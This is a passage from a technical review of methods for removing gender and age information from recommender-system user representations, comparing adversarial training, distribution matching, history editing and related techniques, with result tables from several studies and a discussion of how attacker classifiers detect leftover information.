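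Ganhör and colleagues built Adv-MultVAE by using a gradient reversal layer to attach an adversary to the latent vector of the variational autoencoder described earlier. To balance the groups, they repeated the histories of randomly chosen women in the training data. After training, they froze the model and trained a separate attacker to predict gender from the latent vectors.

| Model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG, top ten |
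|---|---|---|
| Films, ordinary model at its best | 0.707 | 0.621 |
| Films, ordinary model after full training | 0.693 | 0.591 |
| Films, Adv-MultVAE | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Music, ordinary model at its best | 0.717 | 0.211 |
| Music, ordinary model after full training | 0.717 | 0.206 |
| Music, Adv-MultVAE | 0.609 | 0.206 |

Adv-MultVAE removed about two thirds of the attacker's advantage over guessing on films and half of it on music, compared with the ordinary model at its best. But Ganhör and colleagues say considerable bias remains.

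They attribute the small loss of accuracy to longer training. They selected the ordinary model at the point where its recommendations were best, which came early, and Adv-MultVAE at the point where its adversary did worst, which usually came near the end. By then both models had begun to overfit, meaning that they fitted the training data too closely. An ordinary model trained for as long had about the same NDCG as Adv-MultVAE, so the adversary itself seems to have reduced accuracy very little. But removing gender still requires the longer training, so in practice the method lowers accuracy slightly.

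The attackers consistently predicted gender better than the adversaries did. As λ increased, the adversary's balanced accuracy fell and then levelled off, coming close to 0.5 on the film data. Anyone looking only at this number would have concluded that gender was gone, although a new classifier could still detect it. Ganhör and colleagues used the adversary's score to choose which version of the model to keep, so they may have passed over versions that hid gender better.

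### Removing gender and age together

*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* extends this model to several attributes, each with its own adversary and λ. One adversary predicts gender as a category and the other predicts age as a number. The researchers tried all 36 combinations of the λ values 0, 1, 200, 400, 600 and 800 for the two attributes, on MovieLens-1M and on a sample of 8,663 Last.fm users.

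The table shows the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender and its average error in years for age, converted from the paper's percentages. A higher age error means better concealment. The researchers selected two versions of the joint model, the one that best removed gender and the one that best removed age.

| Model | Films: gender | Films: age error | Films: NDCG | Music: gender | Music: age error | Music: NDCG |
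|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.698 | 8.7 | 0.627 | 0.670 | 5.1 | 0.475 |
| Gender removed | 0.591 | 8.7 | 0.612 | 0.530 | 5.2 | 0.465 |
| Age removed | 0.693 | 10.3 | 0.625 | 0.680 | 5.2 | 0.474 |
| Both removed, best for gender | 0.571 | 10.1 | 0.612 | 0.528 | 5.2 | 0.459 |
| Both removed, best for age | 0.590 | 10.3 | 0.611 | 0.534 | 5.3 | 0.468 |

In the film data, removing one attribute barely affected the other, so a recommender with gender removed could still reveal age. Removing both together worked about as well as removing each alone. Always guessing 25, the median age in the MovieLens data, would be wrong by about 10 years on average, so the attacker could learn almost nothing about age. In the music data, the attacker's error in predicting age hardly changed. The researchers suspect that listening on Last.fm is only weakly related to the age people declare, in which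 case there was little information about age to remove.

The joint model's slight lead on gender is not strong evidence that removing both attributes helps. Its scores on films varied by almost six percentage points between test groups, far more than the two-point difference from the gender-only model. The researchers also chose the best joint model from 25 combinations of settings, but the best model for each single attribute from only five settings.

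Increasing the adversaries' weights did not always remove more information about an attribute. On films, gender removal was best with both weights at 400 and got worse once the weight for gender reached 600. The researchers suggest that the adversaries had begun to dominate the encoder's training. The weights had to be this large because the recommender's loss was much larger than the adversaries', whereas Resheff and colleagues got their best results at 0.1. A λ that is moderate for one system may be far too small or far too large for another, so it has to be tuned separately for each.

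### Filters that a user could switch on

The models above treat every user the same way. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, had proposed letting each user choose whether to remove an attribute. They imagine a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies" and assume that anyone who presses it expects recommendations that don't depend on gender at all.

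Bose and Hamilton's system has a filter for each attribute. A filter is a small neural network that turns a user representation into a new one of the same length, with the attribute removed. If a user wants the system to ignore both age and gender, it runs both filters and averages the results. During training, each filter has a 50% chance of being on, so the filters learn to work in different combinations. Bose and Hamilton alternate between two kinds of update instead of using a gradient reversal layer. They update the adversaries five times while keeping the rest of the system fixed, then update the recommender and filters once, and repeat.

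On MovieLens-1M, a newly trained classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.712 before filtering, 0.532 after training with a gender adversary alone, and 0.511 after training with adversaries for gender, age and occupation together. After filtering, age predictions scored lower than always guessing the largest age group would. Filtering also raised the typical rating error from 0.865 to 1.01 stars, or 17%. Bose and Hamilton report a loss of roughly 10% across their film and Reddit data.

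A model trained to remove only age also lowered the AUC for gender to 0.541, quite unlike the later result for variational autoencoders. Bose and Hamilton think this happened because the attributes are correlated. Another possible reason, suggested by the rise in rating error, is that their very strong filtering (λ = 1,000) removed a lot of information about users in general. They acknowledge that as λ grows without limit, the system can meet the adversarial objective by giving every user the same representation, which makes personal recommendations impossible.

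They also checked the predictions themselves, which few of these studies do. For each film, they took the difference between the average rating predicted for women and the average predicted for men, then averaged these differences over all films. Filtering sharply reduced this average. Part of the drop may have occurred because the predictions became less personalized, since a system that predicted the same rating for everybody would have an average difference of zero.

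The filters also worked for combinations of attributes that were not used in training. On Reddit data with ten attributes, each recording whether a user had commented in a particular community, the classifier's AUC was only 0.025 worse for unseen combinations. The method did less well on Freebase, a database of general facts, where the attributes were closely tied to what the model had to predict. The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.98 to about 0.8, while the average rank of the correct answer fell from 285th to 542nd. Bose and Hamilton also raise a social problem. If women press the button more often than men, and filtered recommendations are worse, the button could create a new inequality.

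### Cleaning the neighbourhood

A filter on the user representation leaves the films untouched, and films carry gender too, just as the podcast vectors did in the Spotify study. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, examined this by treating the data as a graph, in which a line connects each user to every film that user has rated. One step from a user are the films. Two steps away are the other people who rated those films, and three steps away are the films those people rated. The researchers averaged the representations found at each distance and tried to predict the user's gender from the result. These are the AUCs on MovieLens-1M:

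| Used to predict gender | Matrix factorization | Graph-based recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own representation | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Films the user rated | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Two steps away | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Three steps away | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The films a user had rated revealed almost as much about the user's age and gender as the user's own representation did. Someone who knew those films could therefore bypass a filter applied only to the user's representation. The graph-based recommender leaked more, probably because it builds each user's representation partly from the surrounding graph.

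Wu and colleagues' method, FairGo, takes the finished user and film representations from any recommender and passes them through filters. Each adversary receives the user's filtered representation and an average of the filtered representations of the films that the user rated, weighted toward higher-rated films. The filters are trained to prevent the adversary from predicting the user's attribute from either one.

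After this treatment, a linear classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.504 for both recommenders. The rating error rose by 5% for matrix factorization and 6% for the graph-based recommender. Bose and Hamilton's method left an AUC of 0.518 and a slightly larger rating error. With only about 1,200 users in the test, a difference of 0.014 in AUC could easily be due to chance, so the better argument for FairGo is that it was designed to prevent the leak. Including the second step of the neighbourhood improved both results slightly but made training slower and harder.

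On Last.fm data, the AUC for predicting gender was only 0.55 to 0.57 (0.5 is chance) before any filtering. There was little gender information to remove, and much of it remained after FairGo's basic version lowered the AUC to 0.543 for matrix factorization and 0.535 for the graph-based recommender.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the favourable results above come from researchers testing their own designs. Newer papers often use adversarial training as a baseline for a competing method, which gives the researchers the opposite incentive. Some also had to adapt the technique to recommenders it was not designed for, but they have tested it on a wider range of systems. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three recommenders, and *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested the version with one adversary per attribute. The table shows the results for gender. NDCG is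 low throughout because the recommender has to find a single hidden item for each user in a large catalogue.

| Test | Recommender | Attacker's balanced accuracy, before → after | NDCG, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | Deep matrix factorization | 0.749 → 0.611 | 0.052 → 0.049 |
| | Neural collaborative filtering | 0.749 → 0.518 | 0.054 → 0.047 |
| | LightGCN (graph-based) | 0.702 → 0.598 | 0.050 → 0.043 |
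| Feng and colleagues, Last.fm | Deep matrix factorization | 0.712 → 0.505 | 0.053 → 0.051 |
| | Neural collaborative filtering | 0.716 → 0.982 | 0.054 → 0.052 |
| | LightGCN (graph-based) | 0.731 → 0.779 | 0.057 → 0.047 |
| Yu and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | Neural collaborative filtering | 0.761 → 0.552 | 0.041 → 0.043 |
| | LightGCN (graph-based) | 0.713 → 0.642 | 0.046 → 0.022 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 0.721 → 0.637 | 0.044 → 0.024 |

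On Last.fm, adversarial training made gender almost perfectly predictable from one recommender's user representations. This is similar to the 86% that Resheff and colleagues found seven years earlier, and recommendation quality again barely changed. Feng and colleagues describe the training as unstable.

The loss of accuracy varies just as much. Yu and colleagues removed most of the gender information from neural collaborative filtering without reducing its accuracy, but halved the accuracy of LightGCN while removing only a third of the attacker's lead. Their variational autoencoder lost almost half its NDCG, compared with about 5% for Ganhör and colleagues' model on the same films. The two tests measured recommendations differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and tuning probably accounts for some of it. Yu and colleagues also raise the practical objections that adversaries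 for different attributes can pull the representation in conflicting directions, and that adding an attribute means retraining the whole system.

The problems also occur outside recommenders. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, describes adversarial removal as potentially unstable, sensitive to how powerful the adversary is, and often incomplete.

Researchers are still trying to make the training steadier. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), designed for recommenders that keep each person's history on that person's own device, applies the reversed gradient to a user only when the adversary has guessed that user's attribute correctly. In the invented example, the reversed gradient would stop changing the woman's representation as soon as the adversary guessed that she was a man, which makes the training less likely to overshoot. In a comparison on MovieLens-1M,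 applying the reversed gradient constantly removed about as much gender information as this rule but gave the worst recommendations, while training the adversary in advance removed the least gender information.

With the new rule and a further safeguard, balanced accuracy in predicting gender on MovieLens-1M fell from 0.703 to 0.514 in one recommender and from 0.720 to 0.554 in another, but only from 0.709 to 0.628 in a third. NDCG fell by an average of 4.5% across all tests.

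When the adversary is trained across users' devices, it can leak the gender it is meant to hide. Each device sends the adversary's gradients to a central server, and these gradients depend on whether the user is labelled a man or a woman. Li and colleagues showed that the server could use them to infer users' gender with up to 90% accuracy. Adding random noise inside the adversary as a safeguard reduced this to 58% in the recommender where the leak had been worst.

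Other researchers remove the attribute without adversarial training. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) does this for recommenders built on language models. It trains a simple classifier to find the direction in the representations that best predicts the attribute, deletes that direction, and repeats the process.

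## Removing an attribute by splitting representations, matching groups or editing histories

Adversarial training is hard to control because two networks learn against each other. Some other methods give the recommender a more definite target. They either confine demographic information to a part of the representation that the system can discard, or make women's and men's representations follow the same distribution so that a classifier can't tell them apart. Others edit users' histories before the recommender receives them.

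### Splitting the latent vector

*Providing Previously Unseen Users Fair Recommendations Using Variational Autoencoders* (Vassøy, Langseth and Kille, 2023) divides the latent vector of a variational autoencoder into two parts, *z* and *b*. Separate encoders compute *z* and *b* from a user's history. The usual decoder is trained to reconstruct the history from *z* alone, and a second decoder is trained to predict the user's age and gender from *b* alone. After training, the system discards *b* and recommends from *z*. It needs age and gender labels only for the users it trains on, not for new users.

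Storing gender in *b* does not by itself keep it out of *z*. Knowing that a user likes films popular with women helps to reconstruct the user's history, so *z* would pick up gender as well. The training objective therefore penalises overlap between the two parts. Training maximises

log *p*(*x* | *z*) + α log *p*(*s* | *b*) − β*D*₁ − γ*D*₂

where *x* is the history and *s* the attributes. The first term rewards reconstructing the history from *z*, and the second rewards predicting the attributes from *b*. *D*₁ is the autoencoder's usual penalty on its latent distributions. *D*₂ measures how strongly *z* and *b* depend on each other.

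Vassøy and colleagues calculated *D*₂ in two ways. One version shuffles the *b* parts among the users in a batch and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of *z* and *b* from real ones. If the two parts were unrelated, shuffling would make no difference and the classifier could not tell the pairs apart. This version again requires a second network, which has to be balanced against the first.

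The other version uses only correlations. If *z* and *b* were single numbers with correlation ρ, the penalty would be −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0 for no correlation, 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for 0.9. This version is simpler to train, but correlation measures only linear relationships. If *b* were spread evenly between −1 and 1 and *z* were its square, the correlation would be 0 even though *b* determines *z*.

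The researchers tested the model only on people who were absent from the training data, partly because many fair recommenders cannot serve newcomers, whose first impression may decide whether they stay. They give the example of a man who wants to be a florist and likes romance films, but first gets recommendations for physical labour jobs and action films.

Testing on new users is also stricter. Vassøy and colleagues explain in their 2026 comparison of fair recommenders that a model can learn the attributes of the users in its training data and cancel them out perfectly, without learning a rule that works for other users. A test on the training users would then give an AUC of 0.5.

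For the experiments, the researchers divided users into those under and over about 35. They compared both versions of the split model with an ordinary autoencoder and with one trained against an adversary:

| Model | Films: gender AUC | Films: age AUC | Films: NDCG | Music: gender AUC | Music: age AUC | Music: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.804 | 0.859 | 0.321 | 0.759 | 0.821 | 0.512 |
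| Adversary | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.280 | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.492 |
| Split, shuffling | 0.687 | 0.695 | 0.277 | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.484 |
| Split, correlations | 0.652 | 0.629 | 0.286 | 0.663 | 0.757 | 0.495 |

Splitting with the correlation penalty worked best on MovieLens-1M, but it lowered the recommender's NDCG by 11%. Its lead over the adversary for gender is smaller than the usual variation between runs, and on Last.fm it hid age less well than the adversary. All of the cleaned models still revealed a good deal about users they weren't trained on.

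Recommending from a random draw of *z* instead of its mean hid more of the information about gender and age. On films, the gender AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and the age AUC from 0.63 to 0.56, while NDCG fell from 0.286 to 0.256. With β reduced to 0.2, random draws gave AUCs of 0.62 and 0.59 and an NDCG of 0.279, a better trade-off between hiding the attributes and recommending accurately. Since the draw happens after training, a site could let each user choose whether to use it.

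### Making two groups look the same

Matching methods measure how far apart the distributions of women's and men's representations are, and train the model to reduce that distance.

Comparing the groups' averages is not enough. Suppose each representation is a single number, two women are at −1 and 1, and two men are both at 0. Both groups average 0, yet anyone could tell them apart. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) solves this by first converting each representation *u* into a much longer list of features, φ(*u*), and then comparing the averages of those:

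MMD² = ‖ average of φ(*u*) over women − average of φ(*u*) over men ‖²

The features usually come from a Gaussian kernel, a formula that gives two users a similarity of 1 if they are in the same place and close to 0 if they are far apart. MMD² can then be calculated from these similarities without writing out the features. It equals the average similarity among women, plus the average similarity among men, minus twice the average similarity between women and men. In the example, with a kernel of width 1, these averages are 0.57, 1 and 0.61 (counting each person's similarity to themselves), so MMD² is about 0.35. If the men moved to −1 and 1, it would be 0.

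Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, applied MMD to recommenders that were already trained, and compared it with a loss that pulls individual women and men together in pairs. Their method needs the user representations and attribute labels, but no viewing histories. Without histories it cannot measure whether the recommendations are still good, so it penalizes the squared change in each representation, assuming that small changes to a representation mean small changes to the recommendations.

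Matching groups is harder when an attribute has many categories. Seven age bands form 21 pairs, and reducing the distance between the groups in every pair at once can make the process unstable. The follow-up paper, *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024), instead compares each group with a common "anchor" distribution, so seven age bands would need seven comparisons.

RAID, the defence that Feng and colleagues compared with adversarial training, also pulls every group towards a common centre, but it does so during training and uses a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. This is based on the least effort needed to move one distribution onto another. If two women are at 0 and 1 and two men are at 4 and 5, the least-effort plan moves each woman by 4. The distance remains informative even when the groups don't overlap.

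RAID chooses the centre *P* that minimises

Σ λᵢ *W*²(*P*ᵢ, *P*) − τ*H*(*P*)

where *P*ᵢ is the distribution of group *i*, *W* is the Wasserstein distance and λᵢ is the group's weight, which depends on its size. With equal weights, the centre in the example would be at 2 and 3. If men had three quarters of the weight, it would be at 3 and 4, so the men would move by 1 and the women by 3. Moving the larger group less is meant to protect overall accuracy, though it also means that the minority's representations change most. *H* is entropy, which is higher for more spread-out distributions. Including it discourages a centre so compact that users lose their individual tastes along with their gender.

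Training starts with the recommendation loss alone, because the groups' positions mean little before the model has learned anything. RAID then calculates the centre, adds a penalty for each group's distance from it, and updates the centre at intervals. Feng and colleagues tested the result with newly trained attackers. Random guessing would score 0.5 for gender and 0.333 for age, which they divided into three groups.

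| Data and recommender | Gender, balanced accuracy | NDCG | Age, balanced accuracy | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, deep matrix factorization | 0.749 → 0.500 | 0.052 → 0.046 | 0.622 → 0.333 | 0.052 → 0.045 |
| MovieLens-1M, neural collaborative filtering | 0.749 → 0.500 | 0.054 → 0.047 | 0.624 → 0.383 | 0.054 → 0.052 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 0.702 → 0.500 | 0.050 → 0.044 | 0.566 → 0.333 | 0.050 → 0.045 |
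| Last.fm, deep matrix factorization | 0.712 → 0.486 | 0.053 → 0.053 | 0.566 → 0.436 | 0.053 → 0.053 |
| Last.fm, neural collaborative filtering | 0.716 → 0.500 | 0.054 → 0.053 | 0.537 → 0.333 | 0.054 → 0.053 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 0.731 → 0.644 | 0.057 → 0.057 | 0.579 → 0.476 | 0.057 → 0.057 |

These results are much better than those of adversarial training in the same experiments, and none of the six gender tests shows the sudden jump in leakage that adversarial training produced on Last.fm. Across all the tests, including those on two more datasets, RAID reduced NDCG by an average of 6%, compared with 15% for adversarial training and 59% for adding random noise to the representations.

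After RAID, attackers could still infer both gender and age from LightGCN on Last.fm, so the paper overstates the result when it describes them as no better than random. The loss in recommendation performance averaged 6%, but it was about 12% for gender on MovieLens-1M. On that dataset, RAID hid gender better than adversarial training did, and the recommendations were about equally good.

The results also depend on the settings. In a separate test of how often to update the centre, apparently also for gender, the attacker's score fell to chance for LightGCN on Last.fm, but NDCG was only 0.045 to 0.048. On MovieLens-1M, NDCG was slightly higher than in the main test, at 0.046 to 0.048, but the attacker scored 0.58 to 0.60. So the trade-off between hiding gender and recommending well remains.

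Feng and colleagues also tried other kinds of attacker on MovieLens-1M. Most scored close to 0.5 for gender. A support vector machine scored 0.41, which becomes 0.59 if its answers are reversed.

### Editing the history

*Making Alice Appear Like Bob* leaves the recommender's design alone and changes its data. Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues first give each item a score for how typical it is of the user's gender. For a woman, the score is

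(share of women who chose the item − share of men who did) ÷ the larger of the two shares

and for a man the sign is reversed. A user's own score is the average over the items in their history (the researchers also tried the median). Here is an invented history of five films that a woman has watched:

| Film | Women who watched it | Men who watched it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 30% | 12% | 0.60 |
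| Period drama | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Musical | 25% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Comedy | 40% | 40% | 0.00 |
| War film | 15% | 25% | −0.40 |

Her average is 0.18. The method edits only the histories of users who score at least as high as the average user, so it edits hers if that average is 0.10. Suppose it may remove up to 40% of her films, which is two. It selects the two with the highest scores, the romance and the period drama, and removes each with a probability equal to its score, which is 60% for the romance and 50% for the period drama. There is a 30% chance that both are removed, which would bring her average to −0.07, and a 20% chance that neither is.

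The method can also add items by looking for the films with the most negative scores among those she has not watched. A film that 1% of women and 10% of men have watched scores −0.9, so the method would have a 90% chance of adding it.

In the main experiments, the limit was 10% of a user's history. The researchers trained three recommenders on the edited data and trained an attacker to predict gender directly from the edited histories. On MovieLens-1M, removing items lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.618 to 0.566 and reduced NDCG by less than 2% in every recommender. Removing items at random instead lowered balanced accuracy only to 0.608, with NDCG 13% to 16% lower. On Last.fm, removal lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.550 to 0.514.

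Adding items to the film histories was meant to lower the attacker's balanced accuracy but raised it to 0.833. The researchers suspect that there were too many films to choose from. Accuracy probably rose because the method selects the most extreme films in the whole catalogue, so many women receive the same few. If ten men and one woman had watched a film and the method added it to the histories of 500 women, the film would become a strong sign that a user is a woman.

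PerBlur, an earlier method from Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson's *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, avoided this when it added items in the same experiment. It picks from films the person might like, based on similar users' histories, so different people receive different additions. But it hardly hid gender either, which could still be predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.616.

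The good result for removal was measured with a weak attacker, whose balanced accuracy was only 0.618 on the original histories. Roy and colleagues reached about 0.80 on the same film dataset, although they also used the ratings. The weaker attacker therefore missed much of the information in the original histories, and may have missed it in the edited ones as well.

### Letting a classifier choose the edits

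A fixed score treats each film separately, but a film's effect on a classifier depends on the rest of the history. VAERel and VAE2Adv, two methods that Vassøy and colleagues (2026) describe, choose the edits using classifiers that predict age and gender from an autoencoder's latent vector.

The encoder calculates that vector from the history, so the system can trace the classifier's gradient back through the encoder to every item. The gradient shows whether each item's presence in the history makes the classifier more or less confident. For a woman, the system might remove a romance film that strongly raises the classifier's confidence that she is a woman, or add a war film she hasn't watched that would lower it. The system makes edits in several rounds until it reaches its budget, the maximum number of items it may change. The autoencoder then processes the edited history as usual.

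VAERel uses one group of classifiers throughout, while VAE2Adv introduces a second group at most halfway through the training budget. The first group may rely on a few items strongly linked to gender and miss weaker links, which the second group can learn once the strong ones have been removed.

This approach edits the input to an already trained autoencoder, so a site can make it optional and show users exactly which items it added or removed. For users not seen in training, the best version brought the AUC for predicting both age and gender in MovieLens-1M to about 0.6. The AUC does not measure how much users' recommendations change. *Mitigating Latent User Biases in Pre-trained VAE Recommendation Models* also changes the input to a trained autoencoder and lets users switch between the original and the cleaned version.

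### Weights that a user can switch on

*Modular Debiasing of Latent User Representations in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* (Melchiorre, Masoudian and colleagues, 2024) offers the same choice without editing users' histories. It builds on ProtoMF, a recommender that describes each user by their similarity to a set of prototypes, which represent typical patterns of taste. ProtoMF used 42 prototypes for films and 64 for music, with similarities between 0 and 2.

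Melchiorre and colleagues froze the trained recommender and learned one weight per prototype for each user. They multiplied the user's similarity to each prototype by its weight to get the cleaned representation. For example, if a woman has a similarity of 1.6 to a romance prototype and 0.5 to a science-fiction prototype, weights of 0.7 and 1.4 would change these to 1.12 and 0.70. Each attribute has its own set of weights, so a user could choose to have gender removed but not age. Taking the weights away restores the original recommendations.

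To learn the weights, the researchers combined the usual recommendation loss with either MMD or an adversary. The table gives the attacker's balanced accuracy, with NDCG in brackets:

| Data and attribute | Chance | No weights | Weights from MMD | Weights from adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, gender | 0.50 | 0.789 (0.0625) | 0.542 (0.0618) | 0.542 (0.0620) |
| Films, age | 0.14 | 0.465 (0.0625) | 0.232 (0.0594) | 0.232 (0.0618) |
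| Music, gender | 0.50 | 0.723 (0.0754) | 0.536 (0.0745) | 0.600 (0.0755) |
| Music, age | 0.25 | 0.581 (0.0754) | 0.299 (0.0626) | 0.390 (0.0755) |

Hiding gender had little effect on recommendation accuracy. Hiding age in the music data with MMD reduced NDCG by 17%, while adversarial training preserved accuracy but left more information about age in the representations. Setting MMD too weak could also make age easier to infer. With its strength at 2 instead of 20, the attacker's balanced accuracy for age in the music data rose from 0.581 to 0.639. The weights also have to keep recommendations accurate, and the researchers think they can store more information about age when MMD is too weak.

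Each prototype corresponds to recognisable films, so we can see what the weights do. On average, they weakened the patterns most typical of a user's gender and strengthened the least typical ones. For women, that meant less romance, drama and comedy, and more action and science fiction. One woman's top ten lost *Clueless*, *Ever After* and *The Lion King*, among others, and gained *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *Terminator 2*. She may or may not prefer the new list, which is a good argument for letting her switch the weights off.

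The researchers trained weights for one attribute at a time and left combinations to future work, so the method has not been tested for users who want both age and gender ignored. The weights probably also reveal gender, since they push women and men in opposite directions, so a company would have to keep them as secret as the original label.

### What each method needs

| Method | Whose age or gender it needs | What it trains | Does it need histories? | Main weakness |
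|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split autoencoder | Users in the training data | The whole recommender | Yes | Still reveals much about new users |
| Matching after training | Every user it changes | Only the user representations | No | Cannot check the recommendations |
| RAID | Users in the training data | The whole recommender | Yes | Incomplete removal on some data |
| Stereotype-based editing | Every user it edits | The recommender, on edited data | Yes | Adding items can expose gender |
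| VAERel and VAE2Adv | Users who train the classifiers | Only the classifiers | Yes | Needs a model that calculates representations from histories |
| Scaling weights | Every user who wants them | Only the weights | Yes | New users have no weights |

Access to histories may matter less than one would expect. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, Feng and colleagues ran RAID both during and after training. Protection was similar, and NDCG was 0.085 during training and 0.081 after. The gap was smaller for Li and colleagues' matching method, which scored 0.0835 and 0.0830.

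The need for labels is harder to avoid in stereotype-based editing, because the choice of films to remove and the scaling weights both depend on the user's gender. Users who want a site to ignore their gender must therefore first disclose it. The split autoencoder, VAERel and VAE2Adv learn a general rule from users who have disclosed their gender, and can apply it to users who have not.

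## How leftover information is found or missed

A classifier may fail to predict gender from a user representation because the information is gone. It may also fail because it is the wrong kind of classifier, because it had too little data, or because the representation kept changing while it learned. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated the last problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using tweets instead of viewing histories.

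### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg trained a neural network to turn each tweet into a list of numbers and to predict from it either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same numbers, and a gradient reversal layer trained the network to defeat it. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on dialect and location.)

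When the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, the researchers froze the network and trained an attacker of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. The other combinations gave similar results:

| Network's task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
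| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries all ended up scoring around 50%, as they would if the training had worked perfectly. For gender, however, the training had removed only about a sixth of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

The attacker did even better on 166,000 tweets that the network had never processed, reaching 59.7% for race. Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the network had cleaned its training tweets and only failed to generalise, but attackers reached 58% to 64% on those tweets too.

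An adversary's score measures how well one classifier predicts gender at one moment in training, so it can miss information that is still there. Suppose the network puts women on the left and men on the right. Once the adversary learns this, the network swaps the sides, then swaps them back when the adversary adjusts. The adversary may be right only half the time on average, even though a line down the middle would separate the groups at almost any moment. An attacker trained after the network is frozen can find that line because the groups no longer move.

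In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) included a penalty that discouraged the network from letting the adversary assign a high probability to the correct group. When there were only two groups, the network learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and a new classifier could still recover the attribute.

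Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a higher λ, and several adversaries at once, but no setting removed the information completely. Five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, the best result for the sentiment task. With ten, the network could no longer learn the task.

The researchers also looked at tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly. These tweets tended to contain rarer words, which may not appear often enough in training for the network to learn to hide what they reveal. Rarely watched films could cause the same problem in a recommender.

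The pattern has since appeared in biology. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, alongside an adversary trained to predict each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and other attributes. The adversary's predictions got worse during training, but logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, could still recover a considerable amount of the information afterwards. Giving the adversary more weight usually reduced the amount recovered but did not eliminate it. Ganhör and colleagues' film recommender shows a similar gap between attacker and adversary.

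Leftover information is especially easy to miss in attribute removal because there is no reference model to compare against. If a user asks a site to forget a rating, engineers can retrain the recommender without that rating and use the result as a reference. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* that retraining does not work for gender, because gender was never in the training data. Researchers therefore define removal as successful when attacks fail to recover the attribute, so the result depends on which attacks they choose.

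### Two attackers, opposite results

In *Making Users Indistinguishable*, Li and colleagues compared two ways of hiding gender in an already trained recommender. They used two attackers, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

The user-to-user loss adds up the squared distances between the representations of women and men:

Σ ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ‖², over every woman *i* and every man *j*

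Distances between two women or between two men don't count. The distribution-to-distribution loss uses the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier to compare women as a group with men as a group.

These are the results on MovieLens-1M with neural matrix factorization. The last row applies distribution matching while the recommender is being trained.

| Method | Neural network's AUC | XGBoost's AUC | NDCG, top ten |
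|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.505 |
| Adversarial training | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.488 |
| User-to-user loss | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.443 |
| Distribution matching | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.503 |
| Distribution matching during training | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.496 |

After the user-to-user loss was applied, the neural network could not detect gender in the user representations at all, but XGBoost could identify almost everyone's gender from them, far more reliably than before. This happened on all three datasets and with both recommenders tested, and XGBoost's AUC was never below 0.97.

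Li and colleagues explain that the user-to-user loss pulled the representations together so tightly that each gender collapsed into a narrow spike near the original average. The neural network could not tell the two spikes apart, but XGBoost could learn where each one was. The collapse also explains the worse recommendations, since it removed most of the information that distinguished users' tastes.

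The loss can be tiny even when a representation completely reveals gender. In an invented example, one of the numbers lies between 0.1000 and 0.1002 for every woman and between 0.1004 and 0.1006 for every man. The squared distances are all below 0.0000004, so the loss is almost zero. But a decision tree can tell women from men by checking whether the number is above 0.1003. A neural network's weights are modest at first, so nearly identical inputs produce nearly identical outputs.

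The other published scores fit this explanation, because the neural network gave almost every user the same label. Rescaling the numbers to a normal range before training the network might have exposed the leak. XGBoost succeeded on users outside its training data, so it had found a real pattern, although the paper describes it as overfitting to the spikes.

Adversarial training also left information that the neural network mostly missed. The network's score fell almost to chance, but XGBoost kept about half of its original lead over guessing. Distribution matching worked against both attackers, whose AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.54 in all the tests. It took 29 seconds on MovieLens-1M, while adversarial training, which also has to train the recommender, took more than 15 minutes.

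### Nine attackers

The follow-up, *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, tested nine kinds of attacker and trained them on 80% of users, up from 10% in the first study. The table shows how accurately seven of them predicted gender on MovieLens-1M, measured by balanced accuracy and again with neural matrix factorization as the recommender.

| Attacker | Untreated | Adversarial training | Distribution matching |
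|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
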